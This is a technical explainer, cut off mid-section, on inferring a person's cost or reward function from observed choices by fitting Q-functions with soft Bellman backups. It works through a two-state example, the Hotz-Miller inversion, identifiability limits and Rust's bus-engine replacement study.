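# Inferring a person's cost function from behaviour by fitting a Q-function with Bellman backups

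## What does it mean to infer a person's cost function from behaviour?

A cost function assigns a penalty to each action a person might take in each situation. A driver's cost function might count minutes, fuel and steep hills, and a physician's might weigh a treatment's risk against its likely benefit. Nobody can observe a person's cost function directly, and most people could not write down their own, but an observer can record their choices. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring from those choices the cost that the person was trying to keep low. It reverses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program starts from a known cost or reward and searches for good behaviour.

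Inferring a person's cost function from behaviour is hard because people look ahead. A driver may take a slow road because it leads to a fast one, so the choice reflects both the immediate cost of driving on that road and the costs expected later. One way to separate the two is to fit a Q-function to the person's choices. A Q-function scores each action by its immediate and later consequences together. The Bellman equation can then be used to subtract the later part, leaving the immediate cost.

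The question dates from the early years of optimal control theory, the study of how best to steer a system over time. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces it to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone watching an optimal controller could recover the coefficients of its quadratic cost. In the 1970s, economists took up versions of it to determine utility functions from decisions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed it for machine learning in 1998. Two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They wanted to use it to teach machines skills by demonstration and to find out what natural systems are optimising. They also found that many different rewards fit the same behaviour, which has remained a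 difficulty for the field.

Economists have developed their own methods for this problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the standard economic and machine-learning models lead to the same equations once their scales match, so results from either field apply in the other.

### Inferring a cost and copying behaviour

Behaviour cloning is a simpler approach that copies the person's recorded choices. It trains a model to predict the person's action from the situation, treating the recorded action as the correct output. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) illustrates how this differs from inverse reinforcement learning with an expert who provides example routes through a city. A cloned model learns which way the expert turns at each junction, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward that makes those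 turns sensible.

If the city never changes, a cloned policy that copies the expert's turns may be enough. Cloning doesn't assume that the expert chooses well, and it doesn't use a Bellman equation. But if a bridge closes, the expert would take a different route, and a list of old turns gives little guidance about which one. Someone who knows how the expert weighs travel time against hills can plan the new route. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) makes this contrast between a cloned policy, which remains tied to the environment where the demonstrations took place, and a reward, which can in principle transfer to a new one. The economist Robert Lucas made much the same argument about government policy in 1976. He argued that people's decision rules are their best responses to circumstances, so the rules change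 when circumstances do, and forecasts that extrapolate the old rules go wrong.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a case where this mattered. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. The rate has varied so little that past data contain almost no evidence of what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax, then calculated how the same buyers would behave under other taxes. Their model predicted that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher tax on petrol, could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. This prediction is hard to check because the tax on new cars has varied so little.

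The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in route planning. Barnes and colleagues (2024) used 110 million trips from Google Maps to estimate a reward with 360 million parameters, covering factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. Recommendations based on this reward improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

Another reason to infer a reward is that writing one by hand is difficult. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even inserting a peg into a hole requires a non-trivial reward when the robot works from camera images, and that rewards for tasks involving people are much harder to write. People can easily demonstrate walking or driving but would find it hard to specify a reward for either.

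According to the review *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice (2026)*, an inferred reward transfers only if it captures a stable preference. If drivers in one city avoid a type of road because it is congested there, and the model records this as a dislike of the road type, its predictions for another city will be wrong.

### States, actions and rewards

The standard setting is the Markov decision process, a model of repeated choice in which what happens next depends only on the current situation and the action taken. A *state* s describes the situation, and an *action* a is one of the options available in it. After each action, the world moves to a next state s' with *transition probability* P(s'|s,a). The *demonstrator* is the person whose choices the observer records. The demonstrator's *policy* π(a|s) is the probability that they take action a in state s.

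Each action has an immediate cost c(s,a). Machine-learning papers more often use the *reward* r(s,a) = −c(s,a). Minimising the cost is equivalent to maximising this reward, as the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era (2025)* notes. The formulas below use r.

A *discount factor* γ (gamma), a number from 0 to just under 1, weights down each further step into the future. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 counts in full now, as 0.5 one step later and as 0.25 the step after that. The demonstrator's aim is to make the expected discounted sum of rewards as large as possible:

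r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + …

A world with two states, A and B, and two actions shows how the quantities fit together. "Stay" keeps the current state and "move" switches to the other one. Both actions always work, so every transition probability is 0 or 1. The discount factor is 0.5. Suppose for now that we know the reward, which is 1 for either action taken in B and 0 for either action taken in A.

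### The Bellman equation

Adding up an endless stream of rewards for every possible plan would be hopeless. Bellman's method avoids this by defining the value of a situation in terms of the value of the situations that can follow it. Write V(s) for the *state value*, the value of being in state s, and Q(s,a) for the value of taking action a there and choosing well afterwards. Then

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')]

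V(s) = max Q(s,a), the largest score among the actions available in s.

Here E[V(s')] is the average value of the next state, weighted by the transition probabilities. The top line splits an action's score into its immediate reward and the discounted value of what follows. In the other line, we assume that the demonstrator takes the best action.

In the two-state world, someone in B should stay there forever and collect 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, so V(B) = 2. Someone in A should move, earning nothing now and half of 2 from the next step on, so V(A) = 1. The scores in A are Q(A,move) = 1 and Q(A,stay) = 0.5, and in B they are Q(B,stay) = 2 and Q(B,move) = 1.5.

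A demonstrator who obeys this equation moves on every visit to A and stays on every visit to B. People's recorded choices are rarely this consistent, even in what appears to be the same situation. Unless two options tie exactly, the ordinary Bellman equation rules out one of them, so even a single choice of that option in the data would have probability zero under the model.

### The soft Bellman equation

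The usual remedy keeps the equation for Q and replaces the maximum with a smoother function:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), with the sum running over the actions available in s.

Choices then follow the *softmax* rule, under which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its score:

π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,b), with the sum running over all actions b,

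or, more briefly, π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)). Better actions are more likely and worse ones remain possible. If two scores are equal, each action has probability one half. If one score exceeds the other by 1, the better action has a probability of about 73%.

The logarithm of the summed exponentials approximates the best score and is never below it. Kang shows that it exceeds the best score by at most the logarithm of the number of actions, which is 0.69 for two actions. The excess is largest when the options are equally good. Including it in V(s') keeps the model consistent, because a demonstrator who will choose by softmax in the next state values that state accordingly. Gleave and Toyer describe such a demonstrator as maximising reward plus a bonus for randomising, while economists derive the same formulas by assuming that each option has a random appeal that the observer cannot see.

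A scale parameter, set to 1 in the formulas above, controls how strongly choices respond to scores. The full rule divides Q by this scale before taking exponentials and multiplies the logarithm in V by it. In the limit of zero, the demonstrator always takes the best action and the rule reduces to the ordinary Bellman equation, while larger scales make the choices closer to uniformly random.

### Backups

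The soft equation defines Q in terms of V and V in terms of Q, so it is not obvious how to solve it, or even that it has a solution. The standard procedure starts with any numbers for Q and repeatedly updates them. Each update, called a *Bellman backup*, computes V from the current Q and puts the result into the right-hand side of the equation to get new numbers for Q. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning (2026)* calls the ordinary version of this procedure, which uses the maximum instead of the logarithm, value iteration.

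Here are the first few soft backups for the two-state world, with the known reward of 1 in B and a starting guess of zero everywhere.

| Backups done | Q(A,stay) | Q(A,move) | Q(B,stay) | Q(B,move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 1.02 | 2.02 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 1.36 | 2.36 | 1.86 |
| Limit | 0.97 | 1.47 | 2.47 | 1.97 |

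The first backup adds the immediate reward, so B looks better than A, but the two actions within each state still have equal values. The second backup carries B's advantage to the actions that lead there, so "move" now has a higher value than "stay" in A. Information about rewards travels backwards through the states one step per backup, which is roughly where the word comes from. After the second backup, all four Q-values rise together towards their limits, and after ten backups each is within 0.002 of its limit.

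The same thing happens in any such model, from any starting guess, provided that the reward and the transition probabilities are known. Kang's proof is short. Take two different guesses for Q whose entries differ by at most d:

1. In every state, the values V computed from the two guesses also differ by at most d. Adding d to every score in a state raises the logarithm of the summed exponentials by exactly d, so smaller changes cannot move it further.
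2. Averaging over next states cannot widen the gap.
3. Multiplying by γ shrinks the gap to at most γd.
4. The reward is the same in both calculations, so it cancels.

A backup therefore shrinks the distance between any two guesses to at most γ times what it was. The equation can have only one solution, because a backup leaves solutions unchanged and so could not bring two of them closer together. The largest error after k backups is at most γ^k times the largest error at the start. Guaranteeing a hundredfold reduction in error takes seven backups when γ = 0.5 and about 460 when γ = 0.99. Rawat and Rust accordingly call the method very slow when the discount factor is close to 1.

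The limiting scores determine how the demonstrator behaves. In A, "move" scores 0.5 higher than "stay", so the softmax rule gives it a probability of 62%. "Stay" also has a probability of 62% in B, where it scores 0.5 higher than "move".

### The inverse question

So far, we have derived behaviour from a known reward. Each backup needed r(s,a), the only input that an observer of real people does not have.

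In the same two-state world, the discount factor is still 0.5 and the softmax scale is still 1, but the reward is no longer given. Instead, the observer has a long record of one person's choices. The person moves in 80% of visits to A and stays in 80% of visits to B. The observer knows these frequencies exactly, knows how the world works, and has to infer what the person wants.

The reward used above is wrong, since it would have produced 62% instead of 80%. The obvious explanation is that the person likes being in B more than that reward implies. But perhaps B is nothing special and A is unpleasant. Or the person may not care about the states at all, only about the effort or tedium of the actions, and finds it tedious to stand still in A and a nuisance to move in B.

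These readings predict different behaviour once the effects of the actions change. Suppose the two actions swap effects, so that "stay" now switches the state and "move" keeps it. Someone who wants to be in B would soon start choosing "stay" in A, because that now leads to B. Someone who finds staying irksome in A would keep choosing "move" there and so remain in A, and a clone of the old behaviour would predict the same. Can an observer who has only the two 80% figures tell which of these people is making the choices?

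## What do observed choices reveal about the Q-function?

The two 80% figures are choice probabilities, which the softmax rule links to scores, so an observer can work backwards from the frequencies towards the Q-function. This only makes sense if there is reason to think that people choose by softmax. Economists and machine-learning researchers give different reasons.

### Private shocks

In the economists' model, every available action has a temporary extra appeal, called a *shock*, on each visit to a state. The person knows the shocks, but the observer doesn't. For example, a driver might take the slow road one morning because it passes a bakery. If ε(a) is the shock to action a, the person always takes the action with the highest total Q(s,a) + ε(a), so the choice is never random. The observer can only calculate how often each action will have the highest total.

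What choices reveal about the Q-function depends on how the shocks are distributed. Researchers usually assume that the shocks are independent across actions and occasions and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve where the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Adding Q(s,a) shifts the curve, so the total for action a falls below x with probability exp(−exp(Q(s,a) − x)).

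Kang derives the softmax rule from this assumption. Write S for the sum of exp Q(s,b) over all the actions b in state s.

1. All the totals fall below x with a probability equal to the product of the separate probabilities, which is exp(−S exp(−x)). The best total therefore follows a Gumbel curve too, shifted by log S.
2. Action a wins with a total of x if its own total is x and all the others are lower. The probability density of this event is exp(Q(s,a) − x) · exp(−S exp(−x)).
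3. Integrating over all values of x gives exp Q(s,a) / S, which is the softmax rule.

The first step also gives the state value. A Gumbel shock has a mean of about 0.577, so the best total averages log S + 0.577. If we shift the shocks to have a mean of zero, the average becomes log S, which is V(s) in the soft Bellman equation. Kang shows that using unshifted shocks would add the same constant to every Q-value without changing the choice probabilities.

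### A bonus for randomness

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning has no hidden shocks. The person chooses a probability q(a) for each action and receives a bonus for spreading the probabilities out. The bonus is their *entropy*, −Σ q(a) log q(a), which is zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely. In each state, the person maximises

Σ q(a) Q(s,a) − Σ q(a) log q(a)

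subject to the probabilities summing to 1. At the maximum, Q(s,a) − log q(a) − 1 − η = 0 for every action, where η is the multiplier that enforces the sum. So log q(a) equals Q(s,a) minus a quantity that is the same for all actions, and this is the softmax rule again. Putting the solution back into the formula gives a maximum of log Σ exp Q(s,a), which is V(s).

Suppose two actions score 1.39 and 0. Always taking the better one gives a score of 1.39 and no bonus. Splitting evenly gives an average score of 0.69 and a bonus of 0.69, which also comes to 1.39. An 80/20 split gives an average score of 1.11 and a bonus of 0.50, or 1.61 in total, which is the highest total of any split.

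Gleave and Toyer derive the soft Bellman equation without assuming that people enjoy randomising. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as minutes driven and metres climbed, and that the observer looks for a policy with the same average feature totals as the demonstrator's. Many policies match these totals, and the principle of maximum entropy selects the most random of them, since any other choice would assume more than the data support. The solution satisfies the soft Bellman equation, with the multipliers on the feature totals acting as reward weights. The policy's randomness can then represent the observer's uncertainty, whether or not the person likes to randomise.

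### Choice data cannot separate the two explanations

Because the two derivations lead to the same equations, Kang concludes that the models assign the same probability to every possible record of states and actions, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. This equivalence requires shocks with the standard spread and an entropy bonus with a weight of 1.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) reaches the same conclusion by comparing algorithms. The paper shows that, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning follows the same gradient as the economist John Rust's nested fixed-point method, which assumes private shocks.

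The explanations still differ about what happened on a particular occasion. When the person in the two-state world stays in A, the shock model implies that staying was the better option that time, for a reason the observer missed. Gleave and Toyer describe the same choice as a random mistake. An observer who wants to help the person would like to know which it was, and would have to ask or learn more about the circumstances. Both explanations may be wrong, since people systematically depart from softmax choice.

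### Fitting the scores

Suppose the record contains N choices, with action a_i taken in state s_i. The usual method looks for the Q-function that gives these actions the highest probability. It is easier to work with the logarithm of that probability, the *log-likelihood*:

L(Q) = Σ log π(a_i|s_i) = Σ [Q(s_i,a_i) − V(s_i)], summing over the N choices, with V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,b).

The full record also includes the moves from state to state. Their probabilities don't depend on Q, so they add a constant to the log-likelihood and have no effect on the fit.

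To see how the fit proceeds, consider one visit to state s and raise Q(s,b) slightly. If the person chose b, the first term rises by the same amount. V(s) rises by π(b|s) times that amount whether or not they chose b. Adding up over all n(s) visits to the state, of which n(s,b) ended in action b, gives the gradient:

∂L/∂Q(s,b) = n(s,b) − n(s) π(b|s)

The gradient for each action's score is the number of times the person took the action minus the number of times the current scores predict. A gradient step therefore raises the scores of actions the person chose more often than predicted and lowers the scores of those they chose less often. The scores stop changing once the predicted and observed frequencies agree. If the Q-function is a neural network, Sanghvi and colleagues' general formula shows that each choice moves the parameters in the direction that raises the chosen action's score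 relative to the policy's average score.

Here is the fit for state A, starting from scores of zero. Each step adds the gradient divided by the number of visits.

| Steps done | Q(A,move) | Q(A,stay) | Predicted share of "move" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 65% |
| 2 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 71% |
| 3 | 0.54 | −0.54 | 75% |
| Limit | 0.69 | −0.69 | 80% |

The two scores move by equal and opposite amounts because the observed shares and the predicted shares both sum to 1, so the gradients within any state sum to zero. The average score in A therefore does not change. If both scores had started at 100, they would have ended at 100.69 and 99.31, and the likelihood would have been the same.

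### The fit is behaviour cloning

The calculation for A is ordinary classification of actions by state, which statisticians would call multinomial logistic regression. It used neither the discount factor nor the fact that "move" leads to B. Fitting an unrestricted Q-function by likelihood is therefore the same as behaviour cloning. The first step in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) is to train any classifier that outputs probabilities. The logarithms of those probabilities can serve as the scores. In A they are ln 0.8 = −0.22 for "move" and ln 0.2 = −1.61 for "stay". They differ by 1.39, as do the limits in the table.

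As long as no choice frequency is zero, some Q-function reproduces the frequencies perfectly under the softmax model. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the person looks ahead, or even that they have stable preferences. The model becomes testable only when the observer restricts it, for instance by allowing just a few reward weights and computing Q from them with Bellman backups. Some patterns of choice frequencies then can't be produced by any weights.

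### The Hotz-Miller inversion

For unrestricted scores, there is no need to climb a gradient at all. Taking logarithms of the softmax rule gives log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). The state value is the same for every action in s, so it cancels when we subtract the equation for another action b:

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)

Economists call this the Hotz-Miller inversion, after Hotz and Miller's *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models* (1993). Hotz and Miller wanted to reduce computation, because earlier methods solved the person's whole planning problem again for every candidate reward. The inversion instead gets information about values directly from the observed choice frequencies. *A Simulation Estimator for Dynamic Models of Discrete Choice*, by Hotz, Miller and colleagues, describes the underlying theorem as a one-to-one mapping between the values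 of the options and the probabilities of choosing them. With Gumbel shocks, this mapping takes the logarithmic form above.

In the two-state world, the person moves in 80% of visits to A, so

Q(A,move) − Q(A,stay) = ln 0.8 − ln 0.2 = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

Staying in B beats moving by the same amount.

### One unknown level per state

The inversion gives only the differences in score between actions in the same state. Adding 10 to both scores in A multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(10), so every probability stays the same. The observer can add a different number to the scores in B, and the probabilities there don't change either. Kang proves that, with unlimited data, two Q-functions fit equally well if and only if they differ by a constant within each state that the person visits.

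The two-state world has four Q-values. The choices determine two differences and leave two levels unknown. With 1,000 states and five actions in each, they would determine 4,000 differences and leave 1,000 levels unknown. More observations make the estimates of the differences more precise but provide no information about the levels.

So the observer in the two-state world can't yet tell which person is making the choices. Someone who enjoys being in B can have a gap of 1.39 in both states, and so can someone who finds it tedious to stay in A and a nuisance to move in B. B is worth more than A to the first person, but the two states can be worth the same to the second. The 80% figures don't determine how the levels of the two states compare, so a whole family of costs can explain the same behaviour.

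### Actions that people rarely or never choose

In a finite record, a single choice can change the estimated gap considerably when one action is rare, because the estimate depends on the logarithm of the choice frequencies. Suppose the observer has seen 100 visits to A. If the person stayed on 20 of them, the estimated gap is 1.39, with a standard error of about 0.25. If they stayed on two, the estimate is ln 49, or 3.89, and one fewer stay raises it by about 0.7, to ln 99, or 4.60.

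If the person never stayed, the estimated gap between the two scores is infinite. The predicted share of "move" is always below 100%, so every gradient step widens the gap and the fit never converges. Under the softmax model, every action with a finite score has some chance of being chosen, so a count of zero only means that the record is too short to show how unattractive staying is. Staying could be slightly worse than an action chosen once in 100 visits, or it could be disastrous.

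*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* suggests clipping, which means replacing very small estimated probabilities with a fixed minimum. This keeps the numbers finite, but the minimum then determines the scores of the actions whose probabilities were replaced. With a minimum of 1%, an action the person never took scores 4.60 below the alternative, and with a minimum of 0.1% it scores 6.91 below. The paper also proves an upper limit on the error in the recovered reward. The part of this limit from estimating the choice probabilities grows with one over the square root of the smallest probability, so it is ten times larger if that probability is 100 times smaller.

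A very consistent expert reveals little about how bad the alternatives are. Occasional lapses help if worse lapses are rarer, as the softmax rule assumes. The likelihood has no term for states the person never visits, so any estimate of their Q-values must come from assumptions about how those states resemble the visited ones.

### The scale of the scores

If the softmax scale is τ (tau) instead of 1, the rule divides every score by τ, and the inversion becomes

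Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = τ [log π(a|s) − log π(b|s)].

The person who moves in 80% of visits to A has a Q-value gap of 1.39 if τ = 1, 2.77 if τ = 2 and 0.14 if τ = 0.1. They may care a great deal about the difference but choose erratically, or care little but choose carefully. We can't use the Bellman equation to tell which, because it still holds and the choice probabilities stay the same if we double the reward, τ and every Q-value.

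As long as the unknown scale τ stays constant across one person's choices, those choices still show which action scores higher and whether one gap is twice as large as another. Comparisons between people are less reliable because their scales may differ. Someone who moves in 95% of visits to A has a gap of 2.94τ, while someone who moves in 80% has a gap of 1.39τ. The first person may want to leave A about twice as much, or may want it equally and have a scale about half as large. Distinguishing these explanations requires outside information about the scale or about the size of some reward.

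### Large-margin fitting

Some methods fit scores without the softmax rule. The large-margin approach requires the recorded action to outscore every alternative by a set amount. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, write the penalty for one recorded choice as

max [Q(s_i,a) + m(a)] − Q(s_i,a_i), with the maximum taken over the actions a.

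Here m(a) is the margin, which is 0 for the recorded action. *Difference of Convex Functions Programming Applied to Control with Expert Data* (Piot, Geist and Pietquin, 2016) sets it to 1 for every other action in its experiments. The penalty is then zero if the recorded action's score exceeds every other score by at least 1, and otherwise equals the shortfall. Without a margin, giving every action the same score would result in no penalty, and the fit could learn nothing. A gradient step raises the recorded action's score and lowers the highest score among the other actions, whereas a softmax step lowers each of the other scores in proportion to that action's predicted probability.

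This works well for someone who always takes the same action in a given state, because the penalty is zero and the fit stops once the gap reaches 1. Under a softmax fit, the scores would keep growing. *Beyond Winning and Losing* (2018) uses the approach to estimate game players' Q-functions directly from their actions, assuming that players try to choose the highest-scoring action.

The method works less well for someone whose choices vary. Suppose the person moves in 80% of visits to state A, and let d be the amount by which "move" outscores "stay". For d between −1 and 1, the average penalty is 0.8(1 − d) + 0.2(1 + d), or 1 − 0.6d, which falls as d increases. Above 1, only the recorded stays incur a penalty, and the average rises. The average penalty is therefore lowest at d = 1, and this would also be true if the person moved in 60% of visits, or in 99%. The method finds the preferred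 action, but the analyst's choice of margin determines the size of the gap. The method also can't determine the overall level of a state's scores, because adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the penalty.

Like the softmax fit, this method is pure classification and ignores where actions lead. Piot and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which classifiers did well when rewards were frequent enough that short-term planning was sufficient. Inverse reinforcement learning did better when rewards were sparse and the demonstrator had to plan further ahead.

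In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*, Klein, Geist and colleagues give the classifier inputs that describe the consequences of each action. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of state features. For each action, they estimate the discounted total of every feature that the expert would accumulate after taking it, and the classifier scores the action by a weighted sum of these totals. This score has the form of a Q-function, and its weights are the reward weights. An expert's record doesn't show what follows the actions the expert avoids, so Klein and colleagues assume that a wrong action only delays the right one by a step, and they estimate its totals by multiplying the right action's totals by γ. This shortcut worked in their experiments with a driving simulator, but their theoretical guarantee doesn't cover it.

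## How do Bellman backups link a fitted Q-function to a cost?

The Bellman equation connects the scores in different states, so the score of moving from state A to state B depends on the value of B. A classifier of actions ignores where the actions lead, so it can't determine how the scores in one state compare with those in another. Researchers use the equation either in the forward direction, where they guess a reward, compute the Q-function it implies and compare the resulting choices with the recorded behaviour, or in the inverse direction, where they fit the Q-function first and then calculate the reward from it.

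### Forward: guess a reward and solve for Q

The forward method is a loop inside a loop:

1. Write the reward as a formula with some adjustable weights, and guess the weights.
2. Apply soft Bellman backups until Q stops changing.
3. Use the softmax rule to compute the choice probabilities, and from them the log-likelihood of the recorded choices.
4. Adjust the weights to raise the log-likelihood, and go back to step 2.

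In the two-state world, suppose the observer assumes the person gets a reward of w for either action in B and nothing in A. The person can reach the same two states from either one, so V(B) is w higher than V(A), and in A the Q-value of "move" is 0.5w higher than that of "stay". The observer starts with w = 1 and adjusts it by Newton's method, which sets each step from the slope and curvature of the log-likelihood.

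| Guess for w | Gap between "move" and "stay" in A | Predicted share of "move" in A |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 62.2% |
| 2.51 | 1.26 | 77.8% |
| 2.76 | 1.38 | 79.9% |
| 2.77 | 1.39 | 80.0% |

The search finds a reward of 2.77 for being in B. It gives a single answer because the observer assumed that the reward depends only on the state. If the observer had instead assumed a penalty for staying in A or moving in B, the same loop would have found a penalty of 1.39 and fit the record equally well.

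### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

*Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) is the best-known use of this loop. It studies the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who was in charge of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month he had to decide, for each bus, whether to keep the engine or replace it with a rebuilt one. A replacement costs money now but reduces later operating costs and the risk of a breakdown.

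Zurcher provided records for 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985. Rust used the 104 newest, which gave 8,156 monthly observations but only 60 replacements. The state x is the mileage since the last replacement, in 90 brackets of 5,000 miles. The reward for keeping the engine is −c(x), where c(x) is the month's operating cost, including what Zurcher thinks a breakdown costs in lost goodwill. The reward for replacing it is −R − c(0), where R is the replacement cost. Adding a constant to the operating cost at every mileage would not change any choice probability, so Rust set c(0) to zero and estimated only how the cost rises with mileage.

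Rust's first version of the model had no private shocks, so it implied that Zurcher would replace every engine at the same mileage. But the engines in the records lasted from about 82,000 to 387,000 miles. Rust therefore added Gumbel shocks to represent facts that Zurcher knew but that were missing from the records, such as that a driver had reported a bus was running smoothly or that the shop had no free service bay.

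Rust estimated the mileage probabilities by counting. A bus stayed in its bracket in 35% of months, moved up one in 64% and moved up two in 1%. He then ran the nested loop with a monthly discount factor of 0.9999. With backups alone, he would have needed about 46,000 per guess to reduce the error a hundredfold. He also used a form of Newton's method for the inner problem, which solved the 90 equations in two steps and took about a minute on an IBM PC. Each evaluation of the likelihood took about four minutes.

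From pooled data on all 104 buses, Rust estimated a replacement cost of 9.76, with a standard error of 1.23, and a monthly operating cost that rises by 0.0026 per 5,000 miles. These figures are in units of the shock scale, which cannot be inferred from the choices. Zurcher also told Rust that a replacement cost $8,062 on average for labour and parts. If 9.76 units are worth $8,062, each additional 5,000 miles adds about $2.17 to a month's operating cost, and an engine with 200,000 miles costs about $87 a month more to run than a new one.

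The shape of the operating cost is less certain. Rust tried straight lines, square roots, cubics and other curves, and compared each with a model that gave every bracket its own cost. His tests could not reject any of the curves. He preferred the straight line and the square root because they were simple and fitted fairly well.

The estimate also depends heavily on how far ahead Zurcher is assumed to look. With a discount factor of zero, the estimated replacement cost falls to 7.31, but the cost of mileage becomes 27 times larger. A manager who ignored future months would replace an engine only if doing so saved a lot that month, so the model can explain Zurcher's replacements only with a steep operating cost.

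Rust concluded that the data reject this short-sighted model. The evidence is strong for the pooled buses (p below 0.001), but his tests also show that the newer and older buses have different parameters. Tested separately, the newer buses give a p-value of 0.029 and the older buses 0.053. Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, re-estimated the model for the older buses with independent code and again found a replacement cost of 10.075, but ten monthly observations fell into different mileage brackets and the p-value rose to 0.078. A later summary, published with the paper's replication data, covers six such tests and describes the p-values as essentially unchanged. So there is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that Zurcher looked ahead, and the estimated cost of mileage changes by a factor of 27 depending on whether the model assumes he did.

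### Why the nested loop is expensive

Kang explains why the nested loop takes so much computation. It needs many backups when the discount factor is close to 1, and each backup covers every action in every state. Each additional variable multiplies the number of states. Rust's single state variable needed 90 brackets, but two such variables would need 8,100 combinations and three would need 729,000. The outer loop repeats the whole calculation each time it changes the weights. The backups also need the transition probabilities, which an observer often has to estimate.

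Kang describes a method that Su and Judd proposed in 2012 to avoid the repeated solving. Their optimiser treats the state values as unknowns alongside the reward weights and imposes the Bellman equation as a constraint. The equation has to hold at the final answer but not at every guess along the way. This works for small problems but still requires the transition probabilities.

### Differentiating Q through the backups

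To adjust the weights, the outer loop needs to know how each of them affects Q. One could change a weight slightly and solve the whole problem again, but this takes an additional solution for every weight. Li, Sui and Burdick (2017), in *Bellman Gradient Iteration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, differentiate the Bellman equation instead. For a weight θ in the soft model, this gives

∂Q(s,a)/∂θ = ∂r(s,a)/∂θ + γ E[∂V(s')/∂θ]

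∂V(s)/∂θ = Σ π(a|s) ∂Q(s,a)/∂θ, with the sum running over the actions available in s.

These equations have the same form as the Bellman equation, except that the derivative of the reward replaces the reward, and an average over the person's choices replaces the logarithm of the summed exponentials. Backups can therefore solve them too.

In the two-state world, let θ be the reward w for being in B, and start with every derivative at zero. The first backup gives a derivative of 1 for both actions in B and 0 for both in A. The second gives 0.5 for "move" in A and leaves "stay" at 0. Raising w by 1 therefore widens the gap between the two actions in A by 0.5, and further backups don't change this difference.

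The maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation has no derivative where two actions tie, so Li and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation, such as the soft state value with a scale of 1/k, which approaches the maximum as k grows. They give the softmax choice rule a separate parameter, b, which multiplies the scores. In their main comparison, k is 10 and b is 1, which describes a person who chooses erratically now but plans as if their later choices will be almost perfect.

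The recovered rewards correlated more closely with the true ones than those from three earlier methods did, on small simulated grids where the true reward was a weighted sum of the features. When the true reward was not such a sum, a method using a neural network did better. Differentiation makes each adjustment more efficient but doesn't remove the inner loop. On a single processor core, one gradient step took 0.004 seconds with 25 states and almost two hours with 14,400. With 14,400 states, the 1,000 steps that Li and colleagues used on the small grids would take 81 days.

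### Improving the reward and the policy together

There may be no need to finish the inner problem before changing the reward. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, alternate between small improvements to the policy and small improvements to the reward. Each round has three steps:

1. Compute Q for the current reward and policy, and make the new policy the softmax of Q.
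2. Take one recorded sequence of the demonstrator's states and actions, and generate another by following the new policy.
3. For each sequence, add up the discounted derivatives of the reward with respect to the weights. Move the weights in the direction of the demonstrator's total minus the policy's total.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, step 3 raises the weight on any feature that the demonstrator collects more of than the policy does. If a driver climbs fewer hills than the model predicts, step 3 increases the penalty on hills.

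This direction is exactly right only if the policy is optimal for the current reward, and after one improvement it usually isn't. Zeng and colleagues show that each policy improvement shrinks the error in Q to at most γ times its previous size, while each change in the weights adds an error at most proportional to the size of the change. If the weights change slowly enough, the policy therefore stays close to optimal for the current reward. With suitable step sizes, both the average error in the policy and the average squared gradient fall in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so the method approaches a point where the gradient is zero. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, this point is the best fit, but if the reward is a neural network, it may be only a local one.

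Zeng and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, using a single recorded sequence from an expert. On a one-legged hopping robot, it scored 3,122, compared with 3,593 for the expert and 20 for behaviour cloning. They also inferred a reward from one version of a robot called Ant and used it to train a disabled version. The resulting policy scored 188, above the 130 and 156 of two earlier methods but well below the 320 from training on the true reward. For this test, they assumed that the reward depends only on the state. The method also requires running its policies in the environment or a simulator, which is rarely possible with a record of human choices.

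### Inverse: fit Q and subtract

The inverse direction starts with a Q-function that already fits the choices. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives the reward:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s')]

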